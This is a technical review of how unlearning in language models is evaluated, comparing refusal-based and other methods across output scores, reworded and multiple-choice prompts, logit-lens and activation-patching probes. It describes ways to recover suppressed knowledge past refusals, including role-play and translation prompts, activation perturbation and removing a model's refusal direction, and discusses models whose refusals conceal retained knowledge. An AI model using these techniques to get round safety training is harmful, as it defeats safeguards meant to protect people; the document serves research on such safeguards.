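The easiest way to test an unlearned model is to ask it questions about the forget set and score its replies. This works even if the model is available only through a company's interface. Most published scores for deflection and random-label methods come from tests of this kind.

### Two scores and a blanket refusal

In their 2024 experiment on making Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people, Yuan and colleagues summarized each model in two numbers, both built from scores between 0 and 1. Five of these scores measure how well a model gives the right answer:

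- word overlap with the true answer
- the average probability of the true answer's tokens
- the truth ratio
- similarity in meaning to the original model's reply
- entailment, the share of replies from which the true answer follows, according to a separate model

A sixth score, token entropy, measures how varied the words in a reply are, which catches endless repetition. With $s_i$ for the individual scores,

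$$\text{utility} = \frac{6}{\sum_{i=1}^{6} 1/s_i}, \qquad \text{forget efficacy} = 1 - \frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i$$

Utility uses all six scores on people the model should still know. Forget efficacy uses the first five on the people it should forget.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything scores zero for entailment, so its utility is zero, but the same replies score highly on the forget set. IDK fine-tuning with the ordinary retain loss had a utility of 0.00 and a forget efficacy of 0.82. Only two of the five scores, probability and truth ratio, do not depend on the wording of the refusal. The probability score barely changed during training, but even a drop to zero would have raised forget efficacy only to 0.90.

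The ranking of methods depends heavily on such choices. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported new scores for the same methods on the same test. It used a harmonic mean for forget efficacy too, and replaced similarity in meaning with token entropy, so repetitive gibberish no longer counts as good forgetting. The table gives both versions of forget efficacy and the 2024 utility scores, which changed by less than 0.03.

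| Method | Utility | Forget efficacy, 2024 | Forget efficacy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Uniform target with retain loss | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| DPO with refusals and retain loss | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| IDK with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| IDK with answer-preservation loss | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

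The uniform target went from the best forgetting score to the worst. Training maximizes the entropy of the model's predictions, but the score penalizes low entropy in the generated text. If all tokens are almost equally likely and the program always picks the top one, a token with a tiny lead can be chosen repeatedly, which lowers the text's entropy. The deflection methods lost little, because "I don't know" is a normal sentence.

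The 2026 study doesn't look like an independent replication, because its results on general tests such as MMLU match the 2024 results to the last digit. Zare Zade and colleagues probably re-scored existing models or reused those figures.

On TOFU's 20-author task, the revised forget efficacy was 0.46 for the uniform target, 0.61 for IDK with the answer-preservation loss and 0.73 for NPO. Gradient ascent with a retain loss scored almost zero. Zare Zade and colleagues then combined the deflection method with their own, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that spreads its attention more evenly over the prompt. Forget efficacy rose from 0.61 to 0.87, and utility rose slightly. They conclude that attention smoothing removes knowledge that deflection alone leaves behind. That may be true, but the score measures only outputs, so it can't confirm that the knowledge was removed.

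Newer deflection methods also do well on scores of this type. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) compares several refusal-trained models on RWKU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its own method had 34 per cent less word overlap with the forgotten answers than ReRULE, the next best, and did less damage to neighboring knowledge than either ReRULE or RULE. Because word overlap rewards refusals, the overlap score mostly measures how reliably each model refuses. Over-refusal was less of a problem in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). After training on a fixed refusal, its model refused or gave a garbled reply in only 4.2 per cent of 4,000 responses to related questions that it should still answer.

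### The same fact in another format

Refusal training teaches the model to respond to questions in a certain way, so changing the format is an obvious check. In RWKU, Jin and colleagues tested models with direct questions, Wikipedia sentences with a blank to fill in, and adversarial versions of the questions that used role-play, misleading instructions, other languages and similar tricks. The table shows the word overlap between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers and the true answers, averaged over 100 famous people whom the model had to forget one at a time.

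| Training | Direct questions | Fill in the blank | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 85.9 | 77.7 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 13.4 | 72.7 | 22.8 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 24.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 46.7 |
| DPO towards invented facts | 38.5 | 46.3 | 41.6 |

Refusal fine-tuning beat the other three methods on both direct and adversarial questions, but fill-in-the-blank prompts could still recover most of the answers. The refusals carried over to the adversarial prompts, which are mostly still questions, but not to sentences with a blank, which don't look like anything in the refusal data. The analysis of the loss would predict this failure.

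Jin and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted passages about the people they were meant to forget. After refusal fine-tuning, the models predicted these passages slightly better than before, but they improved about as much on unrelated passages, so the training had no specific effect on text about the targets.

The DPO version in this table trains the model to favor made-up descriptions of the person over true ones, so it combines a substitute-answer objective with a loss-based term. It lowered the scores in all three formats, though by less than NPO, and it did more collateral damage. The model's score on general trivia fell from 53.5 to 25.8, whereas refusal fine-tuning raised it slightly.

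Results from one model may not generalize to others. On Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model, refusal fine-tuning had almost no effect, with scores on direct questions moving from 47.4 to 46.6, while gradient ascent lowered them to 14.3.

### Multiple choice after a refusal

A multiple-choice test changes the format more drastically. The usual scoring program compares the model's probabilities for the listed options and takes the highest, so the model cannot refuse. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), tests of whether a model has lost a capability have mostly relied on multiple choice and neglected open questions. The two formats can give opposite results for deflection methods.

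*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine existing methods on WMDP's biosecurity questions, using Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. One is a deflection method, IDK fine-tuning with the answer-preservation loss, and one is a uniform-target method. Five are loss-based, and the other two are RMU and a variant called BLUR. None uses random labels. To train the deflection model, Gu and colleagues had another language model turn biomedical papers into quiz questions, then paired each question with a refusal.

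On Llama-3-8B, the refusal-trained model declined 15.0 per cent of the free-text questions, up from 5.9 per cent for the original. The training had no visible effect on the model's ability to pick the correct option in multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy was 70.7 per cent, compared with 71.1 for the original. The table with these figures names Llama-3-8B, but the accompanying text says Qwen3-8B. The table is probably right, because other researchers measured 71.0 per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on the same multiple-choice benchmark.

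A refusal rate of 15 per cent also means that the training affected only a small part of the test set, so this model is arguably a poor example of hidden knowledge. Zephyr is a better example because its refusal-trained version declined relatively often and still had high accuracy, which is why Gu and colleagues call its refusals "shallow and deceptive".

The refusals were also unstable. When Gu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether it was sure it didn't know, the refusal-trained model maintained only 35 per cent of its refusals, compared with 94 per cent for the original model. Multiplied by the refusal rates, these figures mean that after one mild follow-up the trained model still refused 5.3 per cent of questions and the original 5.6 per cent, so the training had made almost no difference. A model that withdraws a refusal may still not reveal the answer, so this test measures how stable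 the refusals are and doesn't directly measure what the model knows.

The loss-based models had a different problem, which was that they often chose an added fifth option even when it was irrelevant to the question. Gu and colleagues first used "I don't know" as this option, always in the last position. NPO chose it on 71.0 per cent of the questions and SimNPO, a simplified variant, on 57.2 per cent. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with a remark about liking the weather in California, the models chose that on 71.1 and 57.2 per cent, so their choice of "I don't know" may not show that they recognized their own ignorance.

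In a further test, the extra option, "I don't know", appeared at a random position. NPO now picked it 19.2 per cent of the time and SimNPO 20.8 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options, so the models had been choosing the option by its position. Gradient ascent and NPO had also made the first token of the reply extremely predictable, giving very high scores to a few tokens that were often unrelated to the question.

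The refusal-trained model chose "I don't know" 22.4 per cent of the time in the shuffled test and the irrelevant option 19.6 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with its high accuracy on four-option questions, since a model that can pick the right answer should rarely choose an irrelevant remark about the weather. The training also reduced Zephyr's score for following instructions from 99 to 27 per cent, which may partly explain the results.

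These results also cast doubt on WMDP's own criterion for success, accuracy near 25 per cent, because a model that has lost the ability to answer test questions scores roughly the same as one that has forgotten the material. On Llama-3-8B, NPO scored 27.7 per cent and SimNPO 28.4 per cent, both close to passing. But on a separate set of general-knowledge questions, the number of correct answers fell from 1,720 to 519 for NPO and to 39 for SimNPO.

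The uniform-target model was in much better shape. On Zephyr it still answered 1,496 general questions correctly, against 1,591 for the original, although its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5 to 54.0 per cent. It hardly ever refused, declining 3.6 per cent of questions about the forgotten material. Equal probabilities for every token don't teach a model to say that it is unsure. (Gu and colleagues propose a method for making models like this acknowledge what they have forgotten.)

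### Rewording, translation and padding

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested how well unlearning holds up when users ask a question differently. They rephrased multiple-choice questions, translated them into other languages, removed technical terms, added filler text, or put five solved questions from an unrelated school subject before them. None of these changes requires access to the model's weights.

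Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and LLMU, the name they use for Yao and colleagues' method, which combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated replies. They left out the training on unrelated replies because it suits question-and-answer data and theirs was plain text. Their version uses only gradient ascent and a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary text, so their results provide no evidence about random-label training.

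The term was partly meant to protect the model's language, so leaving it out may have made the side effects worse. After LLMU removed general biology from Zephyr, the model's perplexity on ordinary web pages, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7.9 to about 2 billion.

The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. "Best rewording" is the highest accuracy from any of the changes. The last two columns cover only the questions to which the model gave a usable answer.

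| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best rewording | After unlearning, answered only | Best rewording, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 68.9 | 33.3 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 59.4 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 29.6 | 30.4 |

Doshi and Stickland emphasize relative gains, which reach 1,750 per cent. The largest came on cybersecurity questions in Farsi, where Llama's accuracy rose from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The unlearned models start far below chance because they often fail to choose any option, and getting them to choose one raises accuracy whether or not they retain the knowledge. For the same reason, Zephyr's improvement from 18.5 to 25.4 per cent after LLMU isn't evidence of recovered knowledge.

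The evidence from Llama 3 with LLMU is much more convincing. Before rewording, it gave usable answers to about 5 per cent of the questions. In Hindi it answered about 77 per cent and got nearly half of those right. On general biology questions, with a collection of Wikipedia articles as the forget set, Llama scored 39.6 per cent after LLMU and 37.6 per cent after RMU when given solved examples from other subjects. Both scores are well above chance but far below the original 69.6 per cent. Taking the best result from many rewordings exaggerates such gains somewhat, but probably not by this much.

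### Stressing the key words

A rewording can work for many reasons. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for a specific one: unlearning may stop the model from using the words in a question that would normally lead it to the answer. To measure how much word $x_i$ matters, they removed it from the question $x$ and recorded the change in the average log-probability of the answer $y$, which has $T$ tokens:

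$$C(x_i) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x\setminus x_i,\, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Words with a large positive $C$ are the key words. On questions about BBC news articles, models relied on much the same key words before and after unlearning in 70 per cent of the cases where they still answered correctly, and in 35 per cent of the cases where they had apparently forgotten the answer. The difference was smaller for questions about the Harry Potter books, at 50 and 28 per cent, and smallest for WMDP's biosecurity questions, at 24 and 18 per cent.

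Zhang and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered correctly before unlearning but not after. They appended a short instruction to focus on some of the original key words, trying different subsets. The instruction didn't supply the answer, because all the words came from the question or were ordinary question words such as "how". On average across six methods, it recovered 51 per cent of the forgotten answers for the news articles, 31 per cent for the books and 54 per cent for WMDP. Simply sampling several replies recovered 34, 15 and 31 per cent.

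Lucky guesses may account for part of the WMDP figure, because the procedure gives the model several attempts at each four-option question. A model that guesses independently three times has a 58 per cent chance of choosing the right answer at least once. The true chance level is probably lower, since replies to such similar prompts won't be independent, and a comparison with a model that never learned the material would help to estimate it. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain the news results, where a typical answer is an exact percentage or an amount of data.

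The six methods were two versions each of gradient ascent and NPO, plus RMU and task vectors. The task-vector method subtracts from the weights the change that extra training on the forget set would produce. Zhang and colleagues tested no deflection or random-label method. Stressing key words may not work on a refusal-trained model, which may already attend to the name in the question because the name triggers the refusal.

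### Questions that use the fact indirectly

Multi-hop questions require the model to combine facts, so they can test for a fact without asking for it directly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such questions in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. One asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. If the model answers correctly, it has probably used his nationality, even if it wouldn't state it.

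Earlier benchmarks mostly used chains like this one. Qian and colleagues added five other forms of reasoning, including elimination, where the model has to rule out the alternatives, and backward inference, where it has to conclude from a false consequence that the premise is false. They measured how much accuracy fell relative to the original model:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

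A value of 100 per cent means that the unlearned model got everything wrong, and a negative value means that it did better than before. These are some of the results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent:

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backward inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 24.1 | 7.4 | 84.0 |
| NPO | 28.4 | 25.3 | 4.7 | 51.9 |
| RMU | 17.7 | 21.5 | 14.3 | 31.1 |
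| PALU | 80.4 | 67.4 | 79.8 | −0.9 |

The benchmark includes no deflection or random-label method. The most similar method it tests is PALU, which partially flattens the model's predictions. PALU did very well on direct questions but had no effect on backward inference. Gradient ascent and NPO showed the reverse pattern, with their weakest results on elimination. Part of that weakness may come from easier guessing, since an elimination question has to mention several candidates and the formula doesn't correct for guessing.

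Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the answers by sampling and by stressing key words. On Qwen3-14B after unlearning with PALU, stressing key words recovered 41 per cent of the forgotten answers to direct questions and 56 per cent of those to multi-hop questions. Multi-hop answers were also easier to recover in most of their other comparisons. Qian and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact but leaves intact related knowledge that the model can use to reconstruct it.

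On Llama-3.1-8B, the same two techniques recovered no more than 6 per cent of the answers after PALU. The model may have been too damaged to use the hints, since its score on Big-Bench Hard, a test of general reasoning, had fallen to half its original level.

### What a reply can prove

A correct reply is much stronger evidence than a wrong one. Suppose a researcher chooses a prompt without using the true answer $Y$. The reply can then depend on $Y$ only through the weights, and a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

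$$I(\text{reply};\, Y) \le I(U(\theta);\, Y)$$

If replies match the truth more often than guesses would, the left side is above zero, so the right side must be too, and the weights still carry the information. If an unlearned model doesn't give an answer under ordinary questioning but does under another prompt, the answer was by definition suppressed.

For multiple choice, one can even put a number on it. With four equally likely options and an accuracy $a$ above one quarter, Fano's inequality says that the weights carry at least

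$$2 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a) - (1-a)\log_2 3$$

bits about the average answer, out of a possible 2. For Gu and colleagues' refusal-trained Llama, with its accuracy of 70.7 per cent, this comes to 0.66 bits. For the original model it is 0.67. Some WMDP questions are guessable from general biology, so not all of this is hazardous knowledge, but refusal training left the bound almost unchanged.

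The argument requires that the prompt be chosen without using the true answer, $Y$. Someone who tries prompts until one produces the known answer is using $Y$ to select the prompt, and even a model that contains no information about $Y$ will eventually produce it by chance. Search methods like the key-word one therefore need a chance baseline. Jin and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test avoids this problem because it uses one fixed prompt per fact.

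The inequality can't be used to show that a model has forgotten something, because a reply can reveal nothing even when the weights still hold all the information. The researcher may have used the wrong prompt, or looked only at the most likely reply when the answer was the second most likely. Ren and colleagues warn that tests that look only at the most likely reply may underestimate what a model has retained, and recommend looking at the whole distribution of outputs. There is even less evidence about deflection, because the studies of rewording, key words and multi-hop questions all left it out.

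A model can score well on forgetting tests while keeping all its original knowledge. In one baseline, Jin and colleagues changed no weights and only instructed the model, in the prompt, to behave as if it had forgotten the person. This lowered the overall forget score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 79.6 to 12.8, where lower is better, compared with 26.2 for NPO and 33.1 for refusal fine-tuning. On the adversarial questions, the instructed model scored 10.3, better than any of the trained methods.

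## Tests inside the network

A model that replies "I don't know" may still have worked out the answer partway through its computation. Anyone who has the weights can check by running the model on a question and recording its activations. Write $a(x)$ for the activations on a prompt $x$ that the researcher chose without using the true answer $Y$. They depend on $Y$ only through the weights, so the theorem that limits what a reply can reveal applies to them too:

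$$I(a(x);\, Y) \le I(U(\theta);\, Y)$$

If someone can read the answer from the activations more often than chance, the weights still contain the fact. Training has only suppressed it, regardless of the model's output.

The logit lens is the simplest tool for reading a model's inner layers. A language model's layers work in sequence, and each adds its result to a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get the logits, which are scores for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this same step to the hidden state from an inner layer, showing which tokens the model would favor if it stopped there. After unlearning, "Paris" might rank near the top in an inner layer but fall far down the ranking by the last one.

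In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a question, replaces some of its activations with those from another model or another run, and lets the computation finish. If the output changes, the replaced activations affected it. When the activations come from another model, the result needs careful interpretation because either model may be the source of the answer.

### Twenty guesses at a deleted fact

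In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the logit lens to compare several objectives on the same facts. They deleted one fact at a time from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. The facts came from CounterFact (587 sentences to complete) and zsRE (454 short questions based on Wikipedia). The researchers kept only facts that GPT-J answered correctly and whose answer was a single token.

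The main comparison used ROME, an editing technique that changes one weight matrix in an early layer. ROME works with any of the objectives, so differences in the results should come mostly from the objective.

The test took the four top tokens from each of five inner layers, 20 guesses in all, and counted a success if the true answer was among them. Patil and colleagues justify allowing 20 guesses with two practical cases. A thief can try 20 passwords, and someone who asked for their address to be deleted would not be satisfied if it reliably appeared on a list of 20. They also ran a test that needs no access to the weights, which sampled 20 replies to rephrased versions of the question. The table gives the percentage of answers each test recovered.

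| Objective | Training target | Logit lens, CounterFact | Rephrasing, CounterFact | Logit lens, zsRE | Rephrasing, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure (loss-based) | Low probability for the true answer | 22.2 | 22.8 | 41.4 | 15.6 |
| Empty response | The word "dummy" | 36.8 | 29.0 | 36.8 | 13.0 |
| Error injection | One false answer | 99.2 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Max-entropy | Equal probability for every token, at many layers | 1.7 | 27.9 | 2.9 | 18.5 |

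When Patil and colleagues tried the max-entropy objective with a constrained form of fine-tuning instead of ROME, it left GPT-J unchanged. The logit lens then recovered 99.3 per cent of the CounterFact answers and rephrasing recovered 75.8 per cent, roughly the same as for an intact model. Compared with these rates, error injection left the true CounterFact answers as visible in the inner layers as before, but all four objectives made rephrasing much less effective.

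The comparison lacks a baseline model that never learned the facts. If a sentence calls for a country, the inner layers may favor well-known countries in general, and 20 guesses will sometimes include the right one by luck. This could make error injection look particularly bad, because the false answer is usually the same kind of thing as the true one. Some of the 99 per cent may therefore reflect knowledge of what kind of answer fits.

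On zsRE, the order of the first three objectives reverses, with error injection leaking least and fact erasure most. Patil and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so the table doesn't support a general ranking of loss-based, deflecting and false-answer training.

The max-entropy objective applies a uniform-target loss to the logit-lens predictions at many inner layers as well as to the output. Its low score is unsurprising, since it trains the model on the same quantity that the test measures. Rephrasing still recovered 28 per cent of the CounterFact answers, about as many as after the empty response, so the objective made the answers harder to recover with the logit lens but not by rephrasing. Its advantage also shrank with MEMIT, a related technique that spreads the edit over three layers. There, the logit lens recovered 34 per cent of the CounterFact answers after max-entropy training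 and 67 per cent after the empty response. On zsRE the figures were 40 and 89 per cent.

"Dummy" is an odd stand-in for a refusal, but Patil and colleagues chose it because it worked better than "I don't know", which they tested separately with ROME on CounterFact. When they trained on "I don't know", the logit lens recovered 54.9 per cent of the answers and rephrasing recovered 32.8 per cent. Genuine deflection therefore leaks considerably more than the "empty response" row suggests. On Llama-2-7B the gap between deflection and fact erasure was wider still, at 62 against 16 per cent. Weak training probably accounts for some of the gap, because the empty-response edits on that model achieved only about three quarters of the intended change in probability.

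These experiments deleted single facts with one-token answers from a very old model. Fine-tuning on hundreds of questions changes many more weights, and later researchers have tested this more directly.

### Transplanting a hidden state

The cleanest form of patching uses a receiving model that never learned the fact. *TULIP* reports such an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 TOFU authors as the forget set and no unlearning. The receiving model, retrained without those authors, was given each question and the beginning of its true answer. On its own it predicted 61 per cent of the next tokens correctly, since many words in an answer are easy to guess. When the researchers replaced its hidden state at the last position with that of the model trained on the authors, it predicted all of them correctly.

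Replacing the state at the final layer almost guarantees that the transplant will work, because only the output step remains. The earliest layer at which it worked is more informative, and this varied widely from token to token. The variation suggests a weakness in methods such as LUNAR and RMU, which act at one fixed layer, because some answers may form before that layer.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned patching into a score and applied it to 150 unlearned models from eight methods. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the TOFU task with 20 authors to forget. Their receiving model is the original one, which knows the answers. They first copy in the retrained model's hidden states at layer $\ell$, at the positions where the model predicts the answer, and record the drop $d_\ell$ in the answer's average log-probability. Then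 they repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's states and record the drop $u_\ell$. If the unlearned states still carry the fact, $u_\ell$ is close to zero. If they carry no more of it than the retrained model's states do, $u_\ell$ is as large as $d_\ell$. The score for one answer is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell d_\ell\,\min\!\big(1,\max(0,\,u_\ell/d_\ell)\big)}{\sum_\ell d_\ell}$$

where the sums cover the layers with $d_\ell$ above 0.05. It runs from 0, for intact knowledge, to 1, for knowledge as absent as in the retrained model.

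If the receiving model has learned the answer, its own later layers could supply it, which would make an unlearned state look more informative than it is. The comparison with the retrained model largely corrects for this, because the retrained model's states go into the same receiver. Lee and colleagues also checked the scale with models trained on part of the forget set. Models trained without 10 per cent of it scored between 0.10 and 0.15, and those trained without half of it scored between 0.46 and 0.50.

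The table gives the score for one model per method. Lee and colleagues picked each model for its balance of forgetting, privacy and usefulness, without using the patching score.

| Method | Patching score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL (imitates a copy of the model with the true answer's logits lowered) | 0.87 |
| Alternate preference optimization | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
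| NPO | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.25 |

A threshold score of 0.77 best separated 30 models that had trained on the forget set from 30 that had not. Only UNDIAL and alternate preference optimization pass that threshold, and UNDIAL did very badly on a separate test of whether the forget-set texts can be identified as training data.

Of the two refusal methods, DPO, which also pushes down the true answer, scored nearly three times as high as IDK fine-tuning. That fits the suspicion that DPO's loss-based half causes most of the forgetting. Alternate preference optimization, which uses a plausible false answer in place of the refusal, scored higher still. This suggests that the substitute answer also has some effect, although one model per method is limited evidence.

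### Why "I don't know" stays shallow

Lee and colleagues broke down one IDK model's results by question type. Its overall score was 0.08. Yes-or-no questions averaged 0.62, while names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions each averaged between 0.03 and 0.05. The yes-or-no questions made up 21 of the 361 questions but accounted for nearly half of the total score.

Their explanation is that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes", so training on it reaches deeper layers, whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a person's name. A simpler explanation is the position of the fact in the answer. The test supplies the true answer up to the point where the fact begins. The answer to a yes-or-no question begins with the fact, so the test supplies none of it, and the fact sits exactly where a refusal would start. For a name, the model first reads an opening such as "The author's full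 name is", and the calculation with free logits predicted that IDK fine-tuning would barely affect what follows such an opening.

In the same study, Lee and colleagues found that the logit lens can overstate erasure. They examined the answer "historical fiction" layer by layer in a model trained using DPO with refusals. A version of the logit lens gave a score of 0.80, which suggests nearly complete erasure, while patching gave 0.21 on the same scale. At the final layer both methods gave 0.25, so the answer was still largely present in the model's predictions, and the logit lens had missed it at earlier layers. Unlearning had probably shifted the hidden states into a form that the later layers could decode but the fixed output matrix could not.

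Lee and colleagues tested only on TOFU and short factual answers. Their score is also capped at 1, so a model that overshoots the retrained model gets the same score as a perfect match.

### Putting the original parts back

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, worked in the other direction and restored pieces of the original model inside the unlearned one. Their main interest was the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that many researchers regard as the store of facts. Its output is a weighted sum,

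$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Each value vector $v_i$ is a fixed set of weights that favors certain tokens. Its coefficient $m_i$ depends on the prompt and determines how strongly the vector contributes.

They used DPO and gradient difference to unlearn ten well-known concepts from each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. The training texts came from OLMo's own pretraining data and from a replication of LLaMA's. Then they restored one kind of component at a time, five neighboring layers at once, and measured

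$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from the original after restoring}}{\text{distance from the original before restoring}}$$

where distance is the mean squared difference between the two models' logits over the next 30 tokens. A value of 1 means that the restored model behaves exactly like the original.

Restoring the value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the outputs of the attention components, which move information between words, gave a recovery above 0.3 in some layers and above 0.4 in others. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised recovery to at least 0.8, and restoring the coefficients and attention outputs together raised it above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it.

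The value-vector result supports part of this, because it shows that changes to those vectors do not explain the model's new behavior. But storing a fact about France takes both a vector that promotes the token "Paris" and a link from the right prompts to that vector, and that link could be gone. The coefficient result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. The restored coefficients come from the original model, which has already computed the answer by its last layers, so restoring them may supply the answer from outside the unlearned model. The experiment shows where unlearning takes effect, but the inequality above doesn't apply to it, and a high recovery doesn't prove that the unlearned weights could have produced the answer.

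### An audit by perturbation

In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the intervention from the unlearned model itself, without outside help. They blurred the words in a question that name the forgotten subject, measured how this changed the activations, and fed the difference back in while the model wrote its reply. They aimed to keep the model from treating the question as sensitive.

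The tests covered rejection tuning, the paper's name for IDK fine-tuning, and three other methods. The table gives the word overlap between the true answers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies on RWKU, first with ordinary questions and then with perturbed activations. The models had unlearned 10, 20 or 30 people, and the questions were always about the same 10. The original model scored 0.79.

| Training | 10 people | 10, perturbed | 20 people | 20, perturbed | 30 people | 30, perturbed |
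|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| DPO towards invented facts | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Before any perturbation, many of these "unlearned" models already did better than the original. NPO evidently failed to make this model forget anyone, and rejection tuning failed with 10 people, so those rows don't show whether forgotten knowledge came back. The main results also don't include a score for the original model under the same perturbation. If the perturbation simply encourages short, direct replies, it could raise word overlap for any model.

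The runs with 30 people are more informative. After gradient ascent, perturbation doubled the score from 0.27 to 0.54, whereas prompt-based attacks without an optimized suffix had lowered it. After rejection tuning, perturbation added only 0.07, but an instruction to play an obedient assistant raised the score from 0.46 to 0.81, level with the original model. Changing the prompt was enough for that deflection model, so there was no need to look inside the network. DPO towards invented facts held up better, and none of the methods tried raised the score above 0.67.

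On TOFU, perturbation barely helped. It raised the score after rejection tuning on 10 authors from 0.21 to 0.25, or about three extra answers on 80 questions, while the original model scored 0.73. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that unlearning works better on TOFU because the developer has the exact data the model learned those facts from.

### Removing the refusal mechanism

A more specific test for deflection is to switch off the refusal, which should bring the answer back if the refusal is all that hides it. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Researchers estimate this direction from the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Removing the direction from the activations prevents most refusals.

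In 2026 one researcher tried removing the refusal direction from six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned biosecurity material, including one trained with IDK fine-tuning and the answer-preservation loss. A failure to recover knowledge is informative only if the direction controls refusal, so the researcher first checked each direction on held-out harmful requests. Only a variant of RMU passed this check cleanly. Its refusal rate fell from 98 per cent to zero, but its accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions did not rise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Removing random directions, or a control direction built in the same way, had no effect either.

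The test could not be used on the deflection model because it already complied with most harmful requests before anything was removed. The original model refused 98 per cent of them. Training the deflection model to say "I don't know" about biology had apparently destroyed its ordinary refusals.

A second probe removed a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set text. The deflection model's accuracy rose from 34.9 to 42.1 per cent, recovering about a fifth of what it had lost from the original 73.2 per cent. RMU recovered 57 per cent of its lost accuracy, and the control directions produced no significant recovery in any model. A single direction for the whole forget set is unlikely to carry over hundreds of separate answers from the original model, so this recovery is better evidence of retained knowledge than recovery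 from restoring late-layer coefficients.

Even so, the accuracy figures overstate the recovery. When the researcher read the RMU model's explanations for questions it newly got right, only 40 per cent supported the correct option. The deflection model had other problems, including an MMLU accuracy of only 47 per cent, so some of its lost accuracy probably reflects general damage. Gu and colleagues' refusal-trained version of the same model kept nearly all of its multiple-choice accuracy.

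*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to distrust the negative result. It compared multiple-choice and open versions of WMDP questions in chat models that had not unlearned anything. On open questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused, the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12. On the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, it was under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The model selected an answer letter in its middle layers, and the refusal signal never built up. Removing the refusal direction left its choice of letter essentially unchanged.

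Disabling the attention components that contribute most to the answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal from under 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random components from the same layers did neither. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

Multiple-choice questions therefore bypass refusal even without an intervention. If a model has hidden its knowledge behind a refusal, its multiple-choice accuracy should already be high, and removing the refusal direction should reveal little more. The experiment on the RMU variant shows that something other than refusal lowered its accuracy, as one would expect of a method that scrambles activations, but it provides little evidence about deflection. A fairer test would remove the refusal direction from a deflection model that still answers coherently and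 then score its replies to open-ended questions.

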